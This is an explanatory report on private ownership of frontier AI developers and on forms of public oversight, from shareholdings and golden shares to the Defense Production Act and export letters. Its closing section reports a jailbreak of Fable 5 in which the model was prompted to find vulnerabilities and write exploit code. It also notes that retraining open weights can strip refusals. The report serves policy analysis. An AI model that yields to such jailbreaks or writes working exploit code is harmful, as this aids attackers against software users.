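# Private ownership of frontier AI and the case for partial public oversight in national security and policing

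## Who owns and controls frontier AI today?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A single general-purpose model can write software, translate a message, summarise a case file or plan a supply route without a separate design for each task. A few private companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop these models. Public agencies such as defence ministries, intelligence services and police forces buy access to these models or buy products that contain them.

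Some people conclude that the public should own the companies. Others would leave ownership unchanged but give public officials enforceable power over particular decisions, or over particular uses such as war and policing. Both proposals need to identify the several different things that can be controlled.

### What a model consists of

A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with arbitrary values. In training, a program runs text, images and computer code through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. In later rounds, they reward answers that human reviewers or automatic graders prefer. These rounds give the model its manner, much of its skill at long tasks and its tendency to refuse certain requests.

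For practical purposes, a model is its weights, which can be stored as a file. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download. Its 671 billion weights take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further, and further training is often enough to stop it from refusing requests.

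Computing power here means specialised chips and the electricity to run them. Training a frontier model can use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a finished model takes far less computing power. A single server with eight high-end chips can hold R1, though a company with hundreds of millions of users needs whole data centres. Many AI companies rent much of this capacity from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. With cloud hosting, the model runs on the provider's machines, and the customer sends a request over a network and gets back an answer but never receives the weights.

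### Four kinds of control

When an analyst in a defence ministry asks a model to summarise reports, up to four different parties have some power over that exchange: the AI company's shareholders, whoever holds the model's weights, whoever runs the servers and whoever set the terms of use.

Shareholders choose the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive, who decides what to train, when to release it and whom to sell it to. But a company can also issue shares without votes. Amazon and Google both own stock in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their class of stock carries no vote except where the law requires one, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, an account of the company's October listing documents.

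Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy the model, alter it and keep using it after falling out with the developer. For this reason, most American developers guard their best weights closely and give customers access to the model only through a server. A company can still acquire legal rights over a model without controlling its developer. Under terms agreed in October 2025, Microsoft keeps intellectual property rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, according to Chambers in *OpenAI restructures as public-benefit corporation*. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's business at the time and had no right to appoint its directors.

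Whoever runs the servers can record requests, slow them down or cut them off. For most customers, that is the AI company or its cloud provider. Classified government networks are not connected to the public internet, and a developer may be unable to see how its model is used there. Anthropic has argued in a US appeals court that it cannot control its models after they are deployed in classified settings, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

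A usage restriction is a contract term that forbids certain uses of an AI company's model. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon stems from its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and on weapons that fire without human involvement. A company that cannot see the servers its model runs on will struggle to find out whether a customer has complied. It still has strong leverage because it controls access to the next model. At the same hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas remarked that AI three months later "will be totally different from the AI of today". An agency with a working copy of the current version would still need the developer's cooperation to get the next one.

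### The companies and their owners

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report republished by ABC News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used the sale of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Elon Musk offered so much more than the advisers' valuation that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that objection. The form requires little else. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society.

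Most of the control over Anthropic comes from two shares that carry no claim on profits. One belongs to a holding company owned by the seven founders and has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide. The other belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees use it to elect a majority of the board. Public investors divide the remaining 49.9% of the vote, and Anthropic warned them in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". Lichtenberg notes that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the public vote. Otherwise, the founders would outvote a government that bought every publicly traded share.

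The founders' votes elect the three directors whom the trustees do not choose. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a check on the trustees' power over one of their four directors, who has "designated" status. When the trustees nominate that person, or dismiss them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the matter to a vote of employees.

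It is less clear who oversees the trustees, who choose their own successors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reviewed the certificate of incorporation as it stood shortly before the listing and found no provision allowing other shareholders to override the trust. Any such mechanism would have to be in the trust agreement, which is not public. In October the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Both know government well, but no public body appointed them.

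A separate body also controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business, now also a public benefit corporation, has been called OpenAI Group. The Foundation alone appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It has this power despite owning a minority of the shares. When the reorganisation closed, it held 26%, compared with roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for current and former employees and investors.

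At OpenAI, the Foundation supervises the Group, but the two boards have largely the same members. All but one of the Foundation's directors also took seats on the Group's board, and one of them was due to give up that seat within a year. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sits on both boards.

Another reason to be careful with legal powers of this kind is that staff and investors can undermine them. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later, while most of the directors responsible for the dismissal left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Staff could walk out and investors could withhold money, which gave them a kind of control that share registers don't record. A government that took over an AI company would depend on the same staff, who could still leave.

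OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. In June 2026 it filed confidential papers for a listing and announced that it had not decided on timing, O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. The commentator Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in November that the company was preparing to list in 2027.

Google DeepMind is part of Google and sells no shares of its own. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023. Google's parent company, Alphabet, trades on the stock market, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each and together had just over half of the votes at the end of 2024. Google also comes closest to having every kind of control, because it trains the models, keeps the weights of the strongest ones, designs many of the chips and owns data centres in which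 the models run.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has moved between corporate homes. Musk founded it in 2023 and merged it with the social network X in 2025. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired the combined business, and in June SpaceX itself went public. Fortune (2026) noted an odd by-product: Tesla, Musk's car company, had just put $2 billion into xAI, so its shareholders now had an interest in a SpaceX subsidiary. The two companies discussed a full merger but ended the talks on 7 December.

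Musk owns about 45% of SpaceX and controls more than 80% of its votes, according to *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An October estimate in *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk* (Chittum, 2026) put his share of the votes at about 85%. His share of the votes is larger than his share of the company because founder shares carry ten votes each, according to Parekh. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document for its stock market listing, lists Musk as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the board. SpaceX also launches satellites for the US military, so Musk now has the deciding vote over two things the Pentagon buys.

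None of these four structures gives a government a board seat or a veto, so the US government has to rely on law, contracts and its influence as a customer.

DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi) have deliberately given up part of their control by publishing the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, run and modify. These Chinese companies still decide what to train and release next, and they can set licence conditions. But neither a developer nor a government that later nationalised it could see what someone does with a downloaded copy, switch it off or take it back. Publication also puts pressure on competitors. In the Associated Press report that ABC News republished, Cornell professor Sarah Kreps asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink some of their safeguards as they compete with Chinese models that have fewer.

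### What the agencies buy

In November 2024 Anthropic, the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. Control was split among the three companies from the start, with Anthropic making the model, Palantir supplying the software around it and Amazon providing the secure hosting. The Department of Defense then began to buy directly. In June 2025 it gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced awards of up to the same amount each to Anthropic, Google and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, an internal service that began with Google's Gemini and was meant for the department's roughly three million military and civilian staff.

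The contracts' value alone does not prove that the department depends on its suppliers. The four contracts allow it to spend at most $800 million in total, about 0.1% of its annual budget. Having four suppliers also gives it some protection against losing any one of them.

The Pentagon's attempt to drop Anthropic is better evidence of its dependence on AI companies. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use", President Donald Trump gave the department six months, until August 2026, to remove them. Meanwhile, Axios reported, the administration was trying to find a way to use Mythos, then Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats. The deadline may have been generous, but officials do not usually need six months to remove a product they hardly use, or seek a newer version of it. The Pentagon appears to depend heavily on the few frontier companies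 as a group but less on any single one, since it can move work among them, though this takes time.

Police forces deal less directly with frontier AI companies and get most of their AI from specialised vendors whose products do a narrow job. The Japanese company NEC supplies face-matching software to the Metropolitan Police in London, and Flock Safety's cameras read number plates for police across the United States. General-purpose models are a newer addition and often come as part of a vendor's product. In April 2024 Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, launched Draft One, which used an OpenAI model to draft police reports from body-camera audio. Police forces buy Draft One from Axon, so public ownership of OpenAI would affect those reports only through Axon and would not affect NEC's face-matching software. It would also not determine who supervises the police.

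### Public ownership as a political question

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, speculated in a 2024 essay about the US government taking over the development of the most powerful AI. By 2026 politicians and companies were discussing a more modest idea, a public share in AI companies. OpenAI reportedly talked about giving the US government a 5% stake, and the government already held a stake in the chipmaker Intel. There were reports that the Indian government might take a small holding in Sarvam AI, which it had supported with public money and computing power. In the United States, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and remarks by Trump on equity stakes brought the subject into national politics. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argued that the nationalisation of AI had already begun, because nationalisation tends to start with equity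 stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government orders, and rarely with a seizure. This is a very broad use of the word, since export controls leave a company's owners and directors in place, as would the small, non-voting stakes that Kalash recommends.

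## How does nationalising an AI company differ from overseeing it?

A company's owner has the right to collect its income, appoint its directors and make any decisions that law and contracts leave open. The owner of an AI company normally also has custody of the weights and release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom to make a model available. A government can hold other rights without owning the company, such as the right to inspect a model before release, veto the company's sale, or set the terms on which customers use its products.

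Nationalisation gives the state all of these rights. Partial public oversight gives it some of them and leaves the rest with private owners. The rights a government needs depend on its aims. For example, a government that fears the release of a dangerous model needs the power to block releases, which a share of the profits doesn't provide. If it wants the public to share in the profits, it needs a right to income more than a right to inspect.

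### Residual control

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides the rights over an asset into two types. Specific rights are those listed in a contract. Residual rights of control cover everything the contract leaves out, and they belong to the owner. In the paper's example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book, then learns that another print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't provide for one. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print more. If the printer owns it, the printer will get a better price for the extra run because the printer can refuse to do it.

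An agency that buys access to a frontier model can write a contract about the uses it knows of, but models gain new abilities every few months, and nobody can list in advance what an army will want from next year's version. When the contract doesn't cover a use, the company decides whether to allow it. This is the best economic argument for owning an AI company instead of regulating it.

The same theory explains the drawback of ownership. In Grossman and Hart's model, the managers of two firms sign a contract, and each then makes investments in the relationship that no contract could specify. Later they bargain over the decisions the contract left open, and whoever owns the assets has the stronger position. A manager who expects to do badly in that bargain invests less at the start. Buying a supplier therefore makes sense only if the buyer's management gains more from having control than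 the supplier's management loses by giving it up. The buyer cannot solve this problem by promising to interfere only when it would help, because residual rights concern decisions that nobody could describe beforehand.

In a nationalised AI company, the managers and researchers working on the next model would have less reason to invest. A government would find it hard to convince them that it would leave them alone. However, the theory is about firms dividing a profit, and a government may want control for other reasons, such as preventing a model's release.

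Grossman and Hart also assume that owning a company does not by itself give the owner new information about it. Any audit that a parent company can carry out on a subsidiary is also possible when the two are separate. They allow for an exception in a footnote, since a contract may sometimes be unable to specify the right to audit. If they are right, a government can inspect an AI company's models without buying the company, as long as it has a legal right of access and staff who know what to look for.

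It is reasonable to treat ownership and control as the same thing for a printing press, but not for Anthropic, whose controlling votes carry no claim on profits. For companies like this, it is safer to consider each right, such as voting or receiving profits, separately.

### From voluntary testing to full nationalisation

The table below shows which rights the state would normally gain from each of ten arrangements, used alone. "Depends" means some versions include the right and others don't. The shareholding rows apply to ordinary shares with equal votes.

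| Arrangement | Income | Directors | Residual control | Weights | Release authority | Inspection | Veto | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | No | No | No | No | No | If the company agrees | No | No |
| Mandatory reporting | No | No | No | No | No | Required reports only | No | No |
| Licensing | No | No | No | No | Can block a release | Yes | Licensed activities | Yes |
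| Procurement conditions | No | No | No | Depends | No | Depends | No | The agency's own use |
| Golden share | Little or none | Depends | No | No | Depends | Depends | Named decisions | Depends |
| Minority stake | Part | Depends | No | No | No | Depends | Depends | No |
| Utility regulation | No | No | No | No | Depends | Yes | Depends | Yes |
| Public option | Public model only | Public developer only | Public model only | Public model only | Public model only | Public model only | No | Public model only |
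| Majority ownership | Part | Yes | Through directors | Through directors | Through directors | Yes | Yes | Through directors |
| Full nationalisation | All | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under licensing, a company needs permission to train or release certain models, and the regulator can attach conditions. Utility regulation comes from industries such as electricity and water, where a private company must serve everyone in its area at prices a regulator approves. A public option leaves private companies as they are and gives the state full rights over a model of its own.

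Armies and police forces already use procurement more than any other arrangement. It can give an agency a great deal of power over its own use of a model, but none over anybody else's. The agency can use that power to loosen restrictions as well as tighten them. An "any lawful use" clause, for example, lets the agency use the model for anything the law permits, which removes limits that the company would otherwise set. The agency gains more control over its supplier without the public gaining any more control over the agency.

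Full nationalisation has a similar weakness, because the government whose soldiers and police use the model would also write the terms of use. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it was a separate company with its own directors. A state-owned developer could do the same only if legislators had made it independent of the ministries it supplied.

### Soft nationalisation

In 2024 AI policy researchers began to use the term soft nationalisation for a gradual increase in government control over a private company without a change of owner. They were responding to predictions, such as Aschenbrenner's, that the US government would bring frontier AI into a single state project like the Manhattan Project. They thought it more likely that the government would add controls one by one as its security worries grew. It might station officials inside companies, require approval for large training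 runs, vet customers, or insist on security clearances for researchers. They expected some combination of these controls to satisfy the government in nearly every case, and thought it would take over a company only as a last resort.

Their main reason was practical. Much frontier AI development takes place inside companies such as Google, which are too large to buy and whose other businesses depend on the same models. This argument is convincing as long as politicians think of AI as an industry. A government that believed a rival was months away from a decisive weapon would probably not let the cost of compensation stop it from nationalising them.

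The term "soft nationalisation" is easy to apply too broadly. Large banks have government examiners working in their offices, and defence companies need clearances for their staff, but these businesses are not generally considered nationalised. The term is most useful when the state's added powers leave the owners with few important decisions to make.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) divides the American path into stages. The first is visibility, through mandatory reports, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. Next is conditional permission, which gives the government a say over some releases and over who may use the riskiest capabilities. Under operational integration, companies run classified development work, and the government directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and power. The government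 would seriously consider seizing a company only if all this failed, or after a crisis. The article lists four developments that could speed up the process: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

So far, the stages have not arrived in order. Anthropic's models were available to intelligence agencies in 2024, and the Pentagon signed its large contracts in 2025. Both are part of operational integration, but the US government had no settled system of conditional permission at the time. The government can also undo earlier steps. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of powerful models to report safety-test results, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

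The government's best-known attempt to control a release was improvised. In 2026 it had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. According to Anthropic, officials believed they had learned of a way around the model's safeguards but gave no specifics. Amazon, whose cloud business hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly alerted them. The Cairo Review treats the episode as evidence that nobody knew who had the authority to delay or restrict a model. The government exercised a form of release authority without owning a share of the company, and the company had no settled way to contest the decision.

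### A tenth of Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay about $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, or 9.9% of the company. Most of the money would come from grants that Intel had already won. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its official notice of the deal, acknowledged that a holding of this size could make a government the largest shareholder.

The government accepted very little formal power with its tenth of Intel. According to Intel, the stake came with no board seat and no right to information. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any others. It may vote freely only where the law requires it, or where a proposal would breach the agreement, stop Intel from complying with it or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. In most votes, the stake therefore strengthens the existing directors,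 and Intel warned other shareholders that this would reduce their influence.

The agreement does give Intel's directors a financial reason not to sell its foundry, the business that manufactures chips, though they remain free to do so. The government received warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price, for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of the foundry. If the shares were trading above $20 then, the government could buy them below the market price, at the other shareholders' expense.

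The government had shown much more power over Intel before it owned the shares. Early that August, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive to resign. Later that month, according to documents from a shareholder's lawsuit described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, told the chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The directors also received a summary in which Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but said that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. In its minutes, the board called the proposed economic terms unattractive, but it approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers deny that the board gave in to extortion and argue that it won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A hearing was due on 10 December 2026.

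Trump used the same kind of influence at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, one with a woman US officials suspected of spying for China. The board reinstated him eleven days later. Trump said of the directors, "I convinced them" (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026, *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*). Nvidia said its board had relied on input from senior officials in concluding that Huang's return posed no national security risk (Mollman, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*).

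This kind of informal influence can be stronger than a minority vote, but no rule determines when a president may use it or for whose benefit. Trump personally held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025.

### One share of US Steel

The US government holds a single share of preferred stock in US Steel, S&P Global reported. It is a golden share, which carries a veto over named decisions whatever its financial size, and this one pays nothing. The government demanded it in June 2025 as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy US Steel. The share lets the government appoint one director. The government can also block cuts to Nippon's promised $11 billion of investment, a move of the headquarters, the transfer of jobs abroad, some acquisitions, and the closure or idling of plants, according to the Harvard Law Review's *White House Secures Corporate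 Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*.

The golden share was first tested within three months. In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois, which employed about 800 people. It then reversed the decision and said it would keep supplying slabs indefinitely. The White House took credit, saying it had needed only "the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). US Steel would not discuss that claim, but the timing makes it plausible. The share seems to have kept the plant running even though it has no financial value. The government's $8.9 billion stake in Intel does not give it the power to stop a factory closing.

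The veto is still narrower than ownership. The government can object to a closure, but it cannot use the share to order US Steel to build a new furnace or change what it makes. It also can't stop the company from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, one of the steelworkers' main fears (*United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal*, Portside, 2026, republished from Bloomberg Law). Granite City's protection expires in 2027, eight years before that of the company's other plants.

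A golden share in an AI company would have similar limits. If the charter named those decisions, the government could block a foreign takeover or the publication of a model's weights, but it could not use the share to order the company to train a model for the army. The charter's drafters would also have to guess which decisions will matter in five years, the difficulty that Grossman and Hart saw in all contracts.

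The Harvard Law Review article favours golden shares because they are more flexible than fixed rules. A company that wants to close a plant can try to persuade the government not to object. But the result then depends on who holds the veto. Spotlight PA (2025) found that US Steel's charter requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while Trump is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House replied that the share belongs to whoever is president. In his November 2025 *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump wrote that he held the share, and he assigned the vetoes to a Commerce Department official and appointed Shapiro, the lawyer from the Intel talks, to the board. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, told Bloomberg Law that the share would give the union real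 leverage under a consistently pro-union president and was otherwise "a wild card".

### China's approach

The Chinese government has less reason than the American one to take over an AI company, because it already has more ways to direct one. A Cairo Review article calls China's approach "state steering". Officials can act through Communist Party channels, security reviews, data rules and the compulsory registration of models. They influence demand through government purchasing, and state-owned companies are building large computing centres that private developers may need. If a company resisted, the article expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and control over its computing power before any change of ownership.

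A takeover would also carry risks for Beijing, because China's best AI companies depend on engineers who could leave and on competition that a ministry would struggle to reproduce. Chinese policy documents on AI discuss at length pay, movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms, which suggests officials know about these risks.

China uses very small shareholdings too. In 2021 a company backed by a state fund bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and now a major AI developer. The purchase came with one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board. The Intel stake is about ten times larger as a percentage but came with no seat. But much of Beijing's steering happens in private, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company made a decision for its own reasons or because an official suggested it.

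### Who owned the nuclear fuel?

The United States has moved one dangerous technology from state ownership to private ownership under licence. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress made a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, the owner of all fissile material in the country (the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction). The Commission also owned nearly all the plants that could produce it. The state made the important decisions but relied on contractors' staff and skills for much of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

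In 1954 Congress allowed electricity companies to own reactors if the Commission licensed them, but the government still owned the fuel and charged for its use. Owning the fuel gave the state a means of control over every reactor in addition to the licence.

In 1964 Congress allowed private companies to own the fuel as well, and it later required them to take over the fuel they had been leasing. The government gave up title but kept most of its control. Companies still needed licences to build a reactor, run it or possess the fuel, and inspectors could still enter. The government also kept the weapons, and it ran commercial enrichment until the 1990s, so American utilities long depended on it for new fuel. If Congress declares war or a national emergency, the regulator can take back fuel and order a plant to operate, though the government must pay compensation.

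Public ownership left open who should oversee the government as owner. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics accused it of neglecting safety to help the industry grow. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave regulation of civilian reactors to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The nuclear case is encouraging for people who want strong oversight without nationalisation, but the government had built that industry during the war and could decide which rights to give away. Private investors built frontier AI, so the government would have to buy or take each right from its current holder. Fissile material is also scarce and cannot be copied, and inspectors can weigh and count it. Because a company or a thief can copy an AI model's weights, legal title to them would be worth little to a government that could not also secure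 the servers where the copies are kept.

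## What can governments already require of private AI companies?

No US federal statute requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model, whereas the Atomic Energy Act requires permission to run a nuclear reactor. US officials rely instead on voluntary agreements and on laws that Congress wrote for steel, patents and weapons exports. Still, a single letter from the Commerce Department in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for every customer. No court has ruled on whether the department had the authority to send it.

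### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to steer factories towards military production, and has renewed it many times since. Under its first title, the president can require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and to fill it before other customers' orders. Presidents have delegated this power to several departments, and the Pentagon places about 300,000 priority orders a year, most of them routine. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. The fine is small for a large company, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

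The act suits an agency that wants something an AI company already sells. When computing power is short, for example, the Pentagon could require a company to process military requests before commercial ones. Whether an order could change the terms of use, or the model itself, is much less clear. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its usage restrictions. He turned instead to a supply-chain risk designation, which excludes a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts. As a result, no court had to decide whether the act allowed such an order.

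The government would point to the statute, which lets the president give an order to anyone he finds "capable" of performing it. Anthropic is clearly capable of retraining Claude. In response, Anthropic would cite the Commerce Department's regulations, which let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. It could argue that a retrained Claude is a new item and that Anthropic's usage restrictions are part of its regular terms. The second argument is weaker if the company has already relaxed those terms for some government customers, and the department could rewrite its regulations anyway.

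There is little precedent for using the Defense Production Act to force a company to make something it doesn't already sell. In March 2020 President Trump invoked the act to have General Motors build ventilators, which it had never sold, but the company had already agreed to make them with a partner. The government probably has a reasonable case for using the act to override a term in an AI company's contract, but a poor one for ordering the company's engineers to train a different model.

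The act also lets the president demand information, by subpoena if necessary, to assess whether industry can meet defence needs. Biden used this power for his 2023 reporting order, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and required companies to report how they protected the weights. The Commerce Department then proposed collecting these reports quarterly. Critics thought that a law about industrial capacity could not support a standing duty to report safety tests, and tech groups threatened to sue, according to NOTUS. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled, so a later president could try again without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

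### Secrecy orders and voluntary tests

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an invention secret, and withhold the patent, if a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security. An inventor who discloses it anyway risks up to two years in prison. A secrecy order lasts a year, but agencies can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. About 6,000 orders are in force.

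The government can impose a secrecy order on an AI company only if the company applies for a patent. AI companies generally protect their weights and training methods as trade secrets, so a company that feared an order could avoid one by not filing. A secrecy order also gives the government no control over a product already on sale.

Most government testing of frontier models happens by agreement with the developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute. EY noted that the administration announced agreements with more developers on 5 May 2026. The Cairo Review identified them as Google, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that the department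 took its announcement offline soon afterwards. CAISI can learn a lot from companies that cooperate, but it cannot make a company submit a model or delay a release.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In spring 2026, the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws alarmed intelligence officials. Until then, the Trump administration had shown little interest in AI safety rules. It drafted an executive order, shelved it when some White House officials and companies objected, and then cut the proposed government review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Trump signed the revised order on 2 June.

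The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help design a pathogen would not qualify. Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other "trusted partners", which they and the government choose together. The public might get the models much later than these partners.

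Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance". But the order leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

In August the White House finalised the framework that the order had called for, and the companies at a White House meeting agreed to it. The test and the threshold are classified, since they would show attackers which abilities worry the government most. The framework was not classified, but the White House kept it private too. One official told Axios that unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry did not know which models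 the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The companies' agreement is voluntary, so public embarrassment is one of the few penalties for breaking it, and that penalty doesn't work if the public cannot read the terms.

The administration unveiled another executive order and an industry accord on 29 September. Vice President JD Vance presented them as evidence that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

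### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend important software. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

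On Thursday evening Amazon called senior officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also contacted officials. On Friday the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified national security threat.

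Anthropic did not comply, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Americans could still use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

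David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Officials also reportedly worried about unauthorised access from China (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon's role was surprising, given its stake in Anthropic. The company would not discuss what it had told the government, and a spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

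In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the vulnerabilities it revealed were minor and already known. The company warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

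Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable kept almost nothing from attackers. The company had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had been shown the Amazon report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. The government has not published contrary evidence, though it may have had classified information.

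Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global reported. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments take part in decisions on ordinary export licences, but the bureau does not have to consult them before it sends such a letter.

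The restrictions lasted two and a half weeks. On 26 June, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing power.

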